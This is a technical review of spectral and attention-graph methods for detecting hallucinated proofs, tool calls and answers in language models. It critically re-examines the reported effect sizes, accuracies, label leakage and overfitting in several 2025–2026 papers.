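The largest effects come from *Geometry of Reason*, which Noël presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The data are 454 proofs of competition problems, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models generated the 300 invalid ones. Noël ran the proofs through seven models and computed the statistics at every layer.

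Noël reports the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, a single threshold can classify about 93% of cases correctly when *d* is 3 and about 69% when *d* is 1. The table gives the strongest statistic for each model, then the accuracy on proofs not used to choose the threshold, for two ways of splitting the data.

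| Model | Strongest statistic | Absolute *d* | Accuracy, nested cross-validation | Accuracy, single held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value, layer 0 | 3.02 | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER, layer 11 | 2.97 | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER, layer 30 | 3.00 | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Entropy, layer 0 | 2.93 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER, layer 26 | 2.43 | 85.0% | 80.2% |
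| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, layer 25 | 3.30 | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness, layer 26 | 2.09 | 83.9% | 73.6% |

Labeling every proof invalid would be right about 57% of the time. The paper's headline accuracies of 85% to 96% use thresholds tuned on the same proofs used to measure accuracy, so the two right-hand columns better estimate accuracy on new proofs.

Another problem with the effect sizes is that the score helped decide the labels. When Lean had rejected a proof but the spectral score classified it as valid, Noël often found on inspection that the mathematics was sound and Lean had failed for a technical reason, such as a missing import. For each model, Noël therefore relabelled a different set of between 33 and 51 proofs as valid. Two people later audited 51 of these proofs, and by Noël's count 64.8% were logically sound. Some of the rest were incomplete proofs in which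 the model had admitted failure. Moving proofs with valid-looking scores into the valid group widens the measured gap between the groups, whether or not the proofs are correct.

Authorship is a bigger concern because people wrote the valid proofs and models wrote the invalid ones, so a score could separate them by style. In one of two controls, Noël compared 16 of the relabelled proofs with 16 faulty proofs, all written by models, and found a *d* of 1.30 for the final-layer Fiedler value but no significant difference in the other statistics. The spectral score had already picked out the relabelled proofs, so some difference was to be expected.

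The other control is more convincing. Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas, and the final-layer HFER in Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.331 to 0.378, a *d* of 1.10. In the main comparison at the same layer, the averages were 0.332 for valid proofs and 0.450 for invalid ones. Damaging the logic thus reproduced about 40% of the gap. The remainder may reflect worse errors in the model-written proofs, or it may reflect who wrote them. (Deleting steps also shortens the text, so even the 40% isn't purely logical.)

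The effect also weakens as proofs get harder. For Llama-3.1-8B, *d* was 6.69 for proofs of one Lean command and 1.31 for those of seven or more. The paper also describes the signal as more pronounced in complex reasoning, but that is based on 12 olympiad problems, all classified correctly. For informal mathematics, *d* was 0.78 on 227 worked solutions processed by Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 76.6% for always guessing the larger class. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, it was 68.4%.

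Token probabilities are a strong baseline on this task. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 proofs per problem, HFER separated valid from invalid proofs with an AUROC of 0.962, while average log-probability reached 0.979 and token entropy 0.971. But HFER was better at picking a valid proof for each problem. Its top choice was valid for 34.2% of problems, compared with 29.8% for log-probability and 22.4% for a random choice. Combining HFER with log-probability raised this to 37.1%, so the two appear to carry partly different information.

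The abstract also claims that disabling attention heads shows a causal link between the signature and induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The paper gives no figures for this ablation, so readers cannot assess the claim, and its limitations section describes the method as correlational.

Noël also says that smoothness works best for Mistral-7B because the model uses sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. One model with a sliding window isn't enough to establish an effect of the architecture. The window doesn't restrict attention in texts shorter than 4,096 tokens, and about four-fifths of the proofs are under 400, although training with a window might have changed how the heads behave. Smoothness was also the strongest statistic for Phi-3.5-mini, which has ordinary attention.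 In the nested cross-validation, the configuration selected most often for Mistral was HFER at layer 30.

In the same tables, a feature can be higher for valid proofs at one layer and lower at another. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs have lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) but higher entropy at layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). Smoothness also changes direction between layers in Llama-3.2-1B. But HFER is lower for valid proofs wherever it appears among a model's ten strongest features.

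### Faulty tool calls

*Spectral Guardrails* applies the same statistics to calls a model makes to external tools, such as a payment service. Here a hallucination is a call with the right format but the wrong content, such as an invented function name. Noël collected 1,000 calls for each combination of model and domain. The models generated these calls themselves, but they did not generate the proofs.

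In the headline result, smoothness at layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls (98.2% recall) with 23.6% precision, which means it flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, including about 690 of the 783 valid ones. Flagging every call would give 100% recall and 21.7% precision. The feature's AUROC was 0.541, barely above chance.

The table shows the same calculation for the main settings. The false-alarm rate is the share of valid calls that the detector flags, calculated from the published recall, precision and counts.

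| Model and domain | Share of calls hallucinated | Features | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 21.7% | Smoothness, layer 26 | 98.2% | 23.6% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 21.7% | Five combined | 97.7% | 34.0% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B, general | 20.7% | Entropy, layer 3 | 94.7% | 22.0% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B, general | 20.7% | Five, chosen for recall | 91.3% | 38.3% | 38% |
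| Mistral 7B, general | 20.7% | Five, chosen for AUROC | 82.1% | 60.5% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, general | 20.0% | Smoothness, layer 7 | 78.0% | 40.0% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, general | 20.0% | Three combined | 86.5% | 45.1% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | 61.3% | Entropy, layer 27 | 95.8% | 64.4% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | 61.3% | Three combined | 86.1% | 81.0% | 32% |

For balanced use, Noël recommends a setting from the finance domain, where most calls were hallucinated. It has 86.1% recall and 81.0% precision, but flags about a third of the valid calls. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same but only 21.7% of calls were hallucinated, as in the general domain, precision would drop to about 43%.

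The most useful result in the table is Mistral's 82.1% recall with a 14% false-alarm rate. Mistral's AUROC was 0.900, compared with 0.79 for perplexity on the same calls. A different five-feature rule for Llama caught 22 of the 217 hallucinated calls in the general domain with no false alarms. That rule could reject a few calls automatically, but it would miss about nine in ten hallucinations.

In an appendix, Noël dismisses perplexity's near-perfect recall on Qwen as illusory because its precision only matched the share of hallucinated calls. Almost the same objection applies to the 98.2% result. On Llama's finance calls, perplexity reached 98% recall at 65% precision, slightly better than the best single spectral feature on both measures. Noël also interprets perplexity's AUROC of 0.27 on Qwen's finance calls as a lack of discriminating power, but reversing the direction of the score would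 give an AUROC of 0.73.

An AUROC of 0.541 does not support Noël's interpretation of the single-layer results, which is that a hallucinating model undergoes a "thermodynamic state change" in which its attention turns into noise. Smoothness is more informative at other layers, with an AUROC of 0.761 at Llama's best layer in the general domain and 0.812 at Qwen's, but these values indicate a moderate shift between overlapping groups rather than a collapse. The signal also weakened when the model sampled its words more randomly. Raising Qwen's sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered its best smoothness AUROC from 0.812 to 0.667.

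Noël finds higher spectral entropy in hallucinated calls for every model tested. For proofs, the paper describes invalid reasoning as having lower entropy. A detector tuned on one kind of text could therefore give reversed scores on the other.

### Free-Energy Signatures

Noël's statistics reduce each layer's spectrum to a few numbers. Khazem instead tries to describe its whole shape, with formulas from statistical physics. The method treats the eigenvalues as energy levels and computes the partition function

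$$Z(\beta) = \sum_k e^{-\beta \lambda_k}$$

at 20 values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100. An eigenvalue much smaller than $1/\beta$ contributes nearly 1 to the sum, and a much larger one contributes almost nothing, so $Z(\beta)$ is roughly a count of the eigenvalues below $1/\beta$. In the four-node chain, with eigenvalues 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, it is 3.96 at $\beta = 0.01$, 2.17 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.00 at $\beta = 100$.

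Three features follow from the partition function at each $\beta$:

- The free energy is $-\log Z(\beta)/\beta$.
- The entropy is $-\sum_k q_k \log q_k$, with weights $q_k = e^{-\beta\lambda_k}/Z(\beta)$. It differs from Noël's spectral entropy because the weights come from the eigenvalues and not from the hidden states.
- The heat capacity is $\beta^2$ times the variance of the eigenvalues under the same weights.

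Khazem adds the spectral form factor, which depends on how the eigenvalues are spaced:

$$g(t) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left|\sum_k e^{-it\lambda_k}\right|^2$$

It is computed at 30 values of *t*, after the eigenvalues are rescaled so that neighbouring ones are about one unit apart. This gives 90 features per layer, or 2,880 for a model with 32 layers, all computed without hidden states.

The headline AUROC of 0.763, an average over six models and six datasets, comes from a logistic regression probe trained on all these features. Khazem calls the descriptor training-free because only the classifier on top of it is trained. The main spectral baselines are also trained probes. Khazem's version of LapEigvals averaged 0.698, and a probe on Noël's four statistics averaged 0.739.

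Khazem also tests a score that needs no classifier. The score is the squared difference between a layer's form factor and the average form factor of random symmetric matrices of the same size, summed over *t* and over layers. The eigenvalues of such random matrices tend not to fall close together, whereas independent random points often do. A standard measure of spacing is about 0.54 for the random matrices and 0.39 for independent points. On HaluEval, a dataset of correct and hallucinated answers, Khazem reports averages of 0.52 for the correct answers and 0.41 for the hallucinated ones.

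The score without a classifier averaged 0.71. Hallucinated answers deviated more from the random matrices than correct answers did on four question-answering datasets, but less on the two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH-500. A user therefore needs some labelled answers from each new task to learn whether a larger or smaller deviation indicates a hallucination.

Khazem's theorem gives only a weak guarantee for this score. It bounds the AUROC from below by the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the largest possible score, minus an allowance for sample size. The largest such ratio that Khazem reports is 0.31, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the detector is no better than chance, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5.

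The figures are also inconsistent. The full set of features averages 0.798 in the ablation experiments but 0.763 in the main results, over the same 36 combinations of model and dataset. Probes trained on Llama-3-8B and applied unchanged to five other models average 0.840 on MATH-500, while the main results average 0.683 on that dataset. Transfer to a new model normally lowers accuracy, so a gain this large suggests that the experiments differed in some unstated way. The baseline using Noël's statistics is also doubtful, because Khazem takes its hidden state from the final token only, and projecting onto the eigenvectors requires a value for every token. The 2.4-point lead over that baseline is therefore weak evidence that the extra features help.

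### The token-difference operator

In *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026) analyse what an attention head does to the vectors it combines, rather than analysing the attention graph. Because a head averages these vectors, it tends to reduce the differences between tokens. The eigenvalues of the token-difference operator measure how much of those differences remains.

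One could try to read this from the matrix $A^{\top}A$, but attention sinks dominate it. If all *N* tokens attend only to the first, its largest eigenvalue is *N*, although the head passes on nothing that differs between tokens. Viganò and colleagues correct for this by weighting each token by the attention it receives. With *C* as the diagonal matrix of the attention map's column sums, their operator simplifies to

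$$D = C^{-1} A^{\top} A$$

Its largest eigenvalue is always 1, and the corresponding eigenvector has the same value for every token. The other eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. For the three-token attention map in the earlier example, they are 0.222 and 0.132, so the head removes most of the variation between tokens.

Viganò and colleagues summarise the eigenvalues with the participation ratio, $(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / (N \sum_k \lambda_k^2)$. It is 1 when all the eigenvalues are equal and $1/N$ when only one is non-zero. In the example it is 0.573. It requires only the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares, which can be computed without an eigendecomposition.

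Their uncertainty score, SAUQ, combines this ratio with the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. In each layer of the middle third of the model, a spectral rule picks one head without using labels. The confidence at step *t* is then

$$c_t = 0.2\,p_t + 0.8\,s_t\,c_{t-1}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the generated token and $s_t$ is the participation ratio. Confidence starts at $p_1$, and a low ratio reduces how much of it carries over to the next token. The layer's uncertainty is 1 minus the average logarithm of $c_t$, and the final score is the highest value among the layers. The recurrence comes from RAUQ, the method in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, which uses attention to the preceding token in place of $s_t$.

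The metric, the normalised Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR), measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain ones. Random discarding gives 0, a perfect ordering gives 1, and a negative value means better answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores. PRR and AUROC values cannot be compared. The table gives averages over four question-answering and two summarisation datasets.

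| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Qwen2.5-7B, questions | Qwen2.5-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUQ | 0.383 | 0.507 | 0.372 | 0.358 |
| RAUQ | 0.368 | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.332 |
| Same recurrence, Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.328 | 0.410 | – | – |
| Same recurrence, log self-attention | 0.328 | 0.417 | – | – |
| Mean token entropy | 0.372 | 0.446 | 0.342 | 0.381 |
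| Perplexity | 0.296 | 0.456 | 0.216 | 0.381 |
| AttentionScore | 0.083 | −0.686 | 0.051 | 0.119 |

SAUQ far outperforms AttentionScore, but the comparison is uneven because AttentionScore does not use token probabilities. Mean token entropy, which does not use attention, also far outperforms AttentionScore. AttentionScore's PRR of −0.998 with Llama on the XSum news summaries shows that its assumed polarity was badly wrong there.

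Comparing versions that share a recurrence tests the spectral part more fairly. With Llama, replacing Laplacian eigenvalues with the participation ratio raised average PRR on question answering from 0.328 to 0.383. Most of this gain came from TriviaQA, where PRR rose from 0.119 to 0.291, with standard errors of about 0.02. The two features performed almost equally on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and CoQA's conversational ones. The gain on summaries was larger, from 0.410 to 0.507, but about half of SAUQ's lead over RAUQ on summaries disappears after controlling for output length.

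Part of the benefit may come from reducing the influence of early tokens in general. When Viganò and colleagues replaced the attention-based weights with weights that depend only on a token's position, the Llama average rose to 0.403 on questions and fell to 0.477 on summaries. With Qwen2.5-7B, SAUQ scored lower than RAUQ on questions and lower than both mean token entropy and perplexity on summaries. Methods that sample ten answers per question outperformed SAUQ on questions for both models, with best averages of 0.421 for Llama and 0.440 for Qwen, but they require generating the extra answers.

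## Training a classifier on the largest eigenvalues

LapEigvals uses labelled answers to determine which heads and eigenvalues matter, so nobody has to choose one layer and one statistic by hand. Binkowski and colleagues published the study in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The figures below come from the version they posted in February that year.

### The procedure

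1. Put each question to the model and save its answer. The main prompt asks for a brief answer and gives five examples, such as the capital of France. Binkowski and colleagues generated one set of answers at a sampling temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most probable word, and another at 1.0, where it draws words with the probabilities it assigns to them.
2. Label the answers with a judge model and discard the refusals. Set aside 20% of the remaining answers for testing, with the same proportion of hallucinations in both parts.
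3. For every head, compute the eigenvalues of the directed attention Laplacian over the prompt and answer together. Each is the average attention a token receives, minus its self-attention weight.
4. Sort each head's eigenvalues and keep the *k* largest, in order.
5. Join the values from all heads and layers into one long list.
6. Reduce the list to 512 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA).
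7. Fit a logistic regression that gives the two classes equal total weight.

Sorting makes texts of different lengths comparable. The first feature of a head is always its largest eigenvalue, whichever token that belongs to. The text must have at least *k* tokens. (The printed formula runs from the *T*-th sorted value down to the (*T* − *k*)-th, which would be *k* + 1 values, but the description says *k*.)

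PCA finds the directions along which the features vary most across the training answers, and each answer's coordinates along the first 512 directions become its new features. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can discard a direction that separates hallucinations well if the features vary little along it.

The class weights matter because most of the datasets contain more hallucinated than correct answers. With 400 hallucinated and 100 correct answers, each hallucinated answer gets a weight of 0.625 and each correct one a weight of 2.5. As a result, the probe estimates the probability of hallucination as if half of all answers were hallucinated, and its output needs recalibrating before a user can read it as a real probability. A deployed detector also has to filter out refusals, because the training data contained none but the probe will still score them.

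Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so with *k* = 100 each answer yields 102,400 features. PCA reduces these to 512, but it requires storing 512 directions with 102,400 coordinates each, or about 52 million numbers. The regression has only 512 weights and an intercept.

Even 512 features are a lot for the smallest dataset, TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions leave about 650 training answers, or fewer once refusals are removed. Without a constraint on its weights, a linear classifier with 512 weights can almost always separate 650 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Binkowski and colleagues used the software library scikit-learn, which by default constrains the weights by penalizing large ones. Overfitting is less of a risk on TriviaQA, which has up to 6,386 training answers.

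### Results on six datasets

The table gives the test AUROC for answers generated at temperature 1.0. AttnEigvals is the same probe with self-attention weights in place of Laplacian eigenvalues, and AttnLogDet uses only each head's average log self-attention weight.

| Model | Probe | CoQA | HaluEval | NQOpen | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LapEigvals | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |
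| | AttnEigvals | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| | AttnLogDet | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LapEigvals | 0.812 | 0.828 | 0.693 | 0.757 | 0.832 | 0.787 |
| | AttnEigvals | 0.724 | 0.819 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.804 | 0.723 |
| | AttnLogDet | 0.700 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.795 |
| Phi-3.5 | LapEigvals | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.795 | 0.872 | 0.777 |
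| | AttnEigvals | 0.771 | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.782 | 0.850 | 0.802 |
| | AttnLogDet | 0.745 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.755 |

LapEigvals scored highest in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. It averaged 0.815, compared with 0.788 for AttnEigvals and 0.781 for AttnLogDet. Its lead over AttnEigvals was largest on CoQA, at 0.062 on average, and smallest on TruthfulQA, at 0.012.

On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, LapEigvals had an AUROC of 0.889 and AttnEigvals 0.843. If the probe's outputs for correct and hallucinated answers followed bell curves of equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of correct answers would catch about 53% of hallucinations with LapEigvals and 41% with AttnEigvals. The true figures could differ, because Binkowski and colleagues report only AUROC.

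Every number in the table comes from one run on one split of the data. TriviaQA has up to 1,597 test answers, so the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.89 is slightly under 0.01, and a lead of 0.046 is unlikely to be due to chance. TruthfulQA has at most 164 test answers, which raises the error to 0.03 or more and makes the ranking close to meaningless. For example, with Llama-3.2-3B, AttnLogDet was the worst of the three probes on TruthfulQA at temperature 0.1 (0.678) and the best at temperature 1.0 (0.795).

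Binkowski and colleagues reported the Llama-3.1-8B probes a second time in a table testing transfer between datasets, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. AttnLogDet has no *k* to adjust, yet its scores on the original datasets changed by up to 0.011 (on CoQA, from 0.769 to 0.758). Three of the 14 wins for LapEigvals are by less than 0.01, so another run could easily reverse them.

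The comparison on answers generated at temperature 0.1 is a partial replication, because it uses the same questions but different answers. LapEigvals scored highest in 16 of the 18 combinations at that temperature and led AttnEigvals by 0.029 on average. Its overall advantage is therefore probably real, though some individual comparisons aren't reliable.

### The number of eigenvalues

Binkowski and colleagues tried five values of *k* from 5 to 100. (The text lists 20 as the middle value, but the figure and the table of best settings use 25.) On TriviaQA, larger values generally helped. LapEigvals was less sensitive to the choice than AttnEigvals, and with five eigenvalues per head it did at least as well as AttnEigvals with 100.

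They then "selected the result with the highest efficacy" for each dataset and model. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set, so they seem to have chosen *k* by its score on the test answers. This tends to inflate the reported score, because the best of five noisy results is partly due to luck.

The inflation is tiny here. When the researchers fixed *k* at 100 for the transfer experiment, LapEigvals scored within 0.001 of the main results on all six datasets. Across all models and temperatures, 100 was the best value in 29 of 36 cases. Most of the exceptions were on CoQA, where the best value was 10 or 25 in five of six cases. Someone building a detector can start with 100 and skip the search if the texts are long enough.

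### One layer or all layers

Binkowski and colleagues also trained probes on each layer separately. LapEigvals scored 0.794 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B using the best single layer, well below the 0.889 it scored using all layers. Using all layers was better in 35 of 36 cases. The exception was TruthfulQA with Phi-3.5 at temperature 0.1, although the researchers write that using all layers was always better.

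No single layer was always best. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.0, the best layer (counting from 0) was 14 for HaluEval, 15 for CoQA, and 29 or 31 for the other four datasets. A single-layer detector would therefore need a new layer search for each model and probably for each kind of question.

The layer also seems to have been chosen by test score, and this matters more than the choice of *k* because there are about 30 layers to choose from. On NQOpen, AttnLogDet's best single layer scored 0.704 on the training answers and 0.757 on the test answers. Probes normally do worse on new answers. Picking the layer with the highest test score favors layers that did well on the test by chance, which would explain a large gap in the other direction. The single-layer scores are therefore somewhat too high, and using all layers helps more than the comparison suggests.

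Averaging over the 18 combinations at temperature 1.0 brings out something that the study doesn't discuss:

| Probe | Best single layer, test | All layers, training | All layers, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.815 |
| AttnEigvals | 0.745 | 0.889 | 0.788 |
| AttnLogDet | 0.715 | 0.868 | 0.781 |

At a single layer, Laplacian eigenvalues (LapEigvals) are no better than self-attention weights (AttnEigvals), which do better in 12 of the 18 single-layer comparisons. The advantage of LapEigvals appears only when the probe combines all the layers.

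### Training scores and the penalty on weights

With all layers, LapEigvals also has the smallest gap between training and test scores in all 18 combinations. Its average gap is 0.06, compared with 0.10 for AttnEigvals and 0.09 for AttnLogDet. Binkowski and colleagues take this as a sign that Laplacian eigenvalues are more robust features.

The scale of the features may also be part of the reason. The default penalty in scikit-learn depends on the sum of the squared weights, so it penalises features with a small numerical range more, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. Multiplying every feature by 10 adds no information, but it has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times weaker. The published procedure doesn't mention rescaling the features or adjusting the penalty.

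The two sets of features probably differ in range. AttnEigvals keeps the largest self-attention weights, which go up to 1. In LapEigvals, tokens with large self-attention weights tend to have very negative eigenvalues, which the top-*k* rule drops first. If the remaining features vary less, LapEigvals is in effect penalized more strongly, which would reduce overfitting when the probe combines a hundred thousand features.

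The scores on NQOpen and SQuADv2 are consistent with a stronger penalty. LapEigvals fits the training answers less well than AttnEigvals for all three models, but it has the higher test score in five of the six cases. On TriviaQA, LapEigvals scores higher on both the training and the test answers for every model (0.901 against 0.876 in training with Llama-3.1-8B). A stronger penalty can't fully explain that result, so the eigenvalues must contain useful information that the self-attention weights lack.

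A fairer comparison would give every feature the same spread and then choose the penalty strength separately for each probe, using only training answers. This takes little computation and is worth doing for any detector, because a probe can fit its training answers much better than new ones. On TruthfulQA with Phi-3.5, AttnEigvals reached 0.998 on the training answers but only 0.802 on the test answers.

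### Temperature

Raising the temperature produces more wrong answers, which changes the class balance. To keep it fixed, Binkowski and colleagues drew 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct TriviaQA answers at each temperature, trained the probes, and repeated this ten times. All the probes improved as the temperature rose, and LapEigvals was the most accurate at every temperature.

The researchers suggest that hallucinations at high temperatures may be of a different kind. Some may be sampling accidents, where the model gave most of the probability to the right word but drew a wrong one. Such an answer might leave clearer traces in the attention maps than a mistaken belief, but the experiment doesn't test this.

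The trend is less consistent on the other datasets than the researchers' summary implies. LapEigvals scored higher at temperature 1.0 than at 0.1 in 15 of 18 cases, but on NQOpen with Llama-3.2-3B its score fell from 0.779 to 0.693 at the higher temperature. Noël found the opposite trend for tool calls, where a higher temperature weakened the spectral signal. It is safest to train and test a probe at the temperature the model will use.

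### Prompts and the comparison with self-attention

Binkowski and colleagues also generated TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B with four different prompts. They set *k* to 50 because some of the texts had fewer than 100 tokens.

| Prompt | LapEigvals | AttnEigvals | AttnLogDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples (main prompt) | 0.888 | 0.842 | 0.842 |
| One example | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.847 |
| No examples, longer instructions | 0.890 | 0.870 | 0.855 |
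| No examples, short instructions | 0.895 | 0.875 | 0.860 |

LapEigvals scores best with every prompt. The standard deviations in the text, 0.05 for LapEigvals, 0.07 for AttnEigvals and 0.016 for AttnLogDet, do not match these scores. Recalculating gives 0.005, 0.016 and 0.007 respectively, which supports the conclusion that LapEigvals varies the least across prompts.

LapEigvals beats AttnEigvals by more than 0.04 when the prompt contains examples, but by only 0.02 when it doesn't. The main results all use the prompt with five examples, where LapEigvals has its largest lead of the four prompts.

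The causal mask probably explains this. The examples come before the question, so their tokens cannot attend to it, and their self-attention weights are the same for every question. For a short trivia question, these fixed tokens make up most of the text, and they fill many of the places in AttnEigvals with values that carry no information about the answer. In LapEigvals, the same tokens are informative because their eigenvalues include the attention they receive from the question and the answer. Four prompts are too few to confirm this, and each prompt also produced different answers, but dropping the fixed tokens from both probes would be an easy test.

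Binkowski and colleagues conclude from the weaker results of AttnEigvals that the "transformation to Laplacian is the crucial step". But AttnEigvals contains only self-attention weights. Moving from it to LapEigvals adds the attention that each token receives from later tokens and changes which tokens make the top *k*. The gain shows that attention received is useful to a probe, but not that it must be combined with self-attention in the form of a Laplacian.

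The significance test that motivated the method can't settle this either, because it counted each answer's ten eigenvalues as separate examples. In the extreme case where all ten were identical, a head with no real difference between correct and hallucinated answers would pass the 5% threshold more than half the time. The eigenvalues' advantage in the test also varied between datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, 87% of heads passed for the eigenvalues and 40% for log self-attention, but on HaluEval the figures were 93% and 91%.

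A direct test of the Laplacian would need two more probes with the same *k*, PCA and tuned penalty. One would use only the average attention each token receives. The other would use that average and the self-attention weight as separate features, with tokens in the same order as in LapEigvals. If the second probe matched LapEigvals, the subtraction would halve the number of features but would not explain the accuracy.

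## Where labels enter the training-free methods

Training-free scores have no weights to learn, but they can still overfit a small sample if researchers use labelled answers to choose the layer, threshold and direction (whether high or low values indicate a hallucination).

Using labels to choose the direction and threshold of a "training-free" score is similar to training, because the resulting decision rule has the same form as logistic regression on a single feature *x*. Logistic regression flags an answer when $wx + b$ is positive, so the sign of *w* gives the direction and $-b/w$ gives the threshold.

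### How much each method takes from labels

The table starts with the methods that take least from labels.

| What the labels decide | Method | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AttentionScore over all layers | Fixed formula and direction |
| | SAUQ | A spectral rule picks the heads without labels |
| Direction | Khazem's random-matrix score | Direction differs between question answering and mathematics |
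| | Single features of Dahlem and colleagues | Direction set on the answers used for reporting |
| Threshold | Noël's detector of false statements | One threshold per subject domain |
| Layer or statistic | AttentionScore at layer 21 | One layer out of 32 |
| | Noël's proof detector | Statistic, layer, direction and threshold all chosen; headline accuracy uses the same proofs |
| Weights for a few values | Probe of Dahlem and colleagues | Three or four features, scored on answers left out of training |
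| Weights for a thousand or more values | Lookback Lens, AttnLogDet | One feature per head |
| | Free-Energy Signatures | 2,880 features for a 32-layer model |
| | LapEigvals | Up to 102,400 features before PCA; *k* apparently chosen by test score |

Dahlem and colleagues report a feature's AUROC or 1 minus its AUROC, whichever is larger. They state that this measures how much signal the feature carries, not how well a label-free detector would work. They estimate that a user needs 50 to 100 labelled examples to determine whether high or low values indicate hallucination. They also fitted a logistic regression to three summaries of how well attention connects the tokens. Adding a fourth feature, which measures how asymmetric the attention is, raised the AUROC by 0.012 on average, and the gain was statistically clear in 5 of 15 cases. These regressions have only four or five parameters, so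 the labels needed to set the direction of a single feature might be enough to train them.

Noël's proof detector is harder to place because the paper describes its use of labels in conflicting ways. It describes the classifier as having one parameter, the threshold. But Noël also chose the statistic, the layer and the direction, and for Llama-3.1-8B there were 160 combinations of statistic and layer to choose from. (The tool-call detectors involve the same four choices, and their published counts cover all 1,000 calls, with none visibly set aside for calibration.)

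The abstract credits the method with 98% of the AUROC of a fully supervised probe, using zero labels. The comparison behind this claim contains four detectors:

| Detector | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Published probe on hidden states | Millions | 0.981 |
| HFER, calibrated | 50 | 0.962 |
| Noël's linear probe | 363 | 0.949 |
| HFER, uncalibrated | 0 | 0.923 |

The 98% figure is for the version that uses 50 labels. Without labels, HFER reaches 94% of the supervised score. Changing the threshold doesn't affect AUROC, so the labels must have changed how the detector ranked the proofs, most likely by selecting a different layer.

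The accuracies of 82.8% to 85.9% come from nested cross-validation, in which each round tunes on about 363 of the 454 proofs, all from the same collection as the test proofs, although Noël presents these accuracies as a worst case with "no target distribution access". The higher accuracies, which Noël considers appropriate for someone who calibrates on about 50 examples, come from tuning on all 454 proofs, so neither set of figures measures the accuracy achievable with 50 labels.

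The gap between the two sets also looks too large to result from calibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy falls from 94.1% to 85.9%, yet moving the threshold by 10% in either direction lowers it by at most 1.2 points. The 39 proofs that Noël relabelled as valid for this model, 8.6% of the data, may explain the rest. If the cross-validation used Lean's original verdicts, a detector that classified those proofs as valid would lose 8.6 points, close to the observed 8.2. The same calculation gives 11.2 points for Llama-3.2-1B, where the gap is 11.7, but 7.9 points for Mistral-7B, where the gap is only 2.0. The explanation is therefore plausible but not established.

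### AttentionScore and AttnLogDet

Comparing AttentionScore with AttnLogDet shows most clearly what supervision adds. Both use the same self-attention values, but AttentionScore weights all heads equally, while AttnLogDet learns a weight for each head. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Binkowski and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.532 for AttentionScore and 0.842 for AttnLogDet.

Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset in that study, AttnLogDet averages 0.543 without labels and 0.781 with them, a gain of 0.24 from the same features. Replacing those features with Laplacian eigenvalues, still with supervision, adds another 0.03. Most of the difference between a trained spectral probe and an untrained score therefore comes from the training.

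Equal weighting can lose a signal when heads shift in opposite directions. Suppose the average log self-attention in head A is −2.0 for correct answers and −2.5 for hallucinated ones, while in head B it is −3.0 for correct answers and −2.5 for hallucinated ones. The sum averages −5.0 for both kinds of answer. If the values in each head vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, either head alone has an AUROC of 0.76, but their sum has an AUROC of 0.50. A probe can give the heads weights of opposite sign, which raises the AUROC to 0.84.

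Equal weighting can also fail when every informative head shifts the same way. Suppose 10 of 1,024 independent heads each have an AUROC of 0.76 and the others contain only noise. The sum of all the heads then has an AUROC of 0.59, while the sum of just those ten has 0.99. Real heads are not independent, so these figures exaggerate what a probe could gain, but the noisy heads still dilute the signal.

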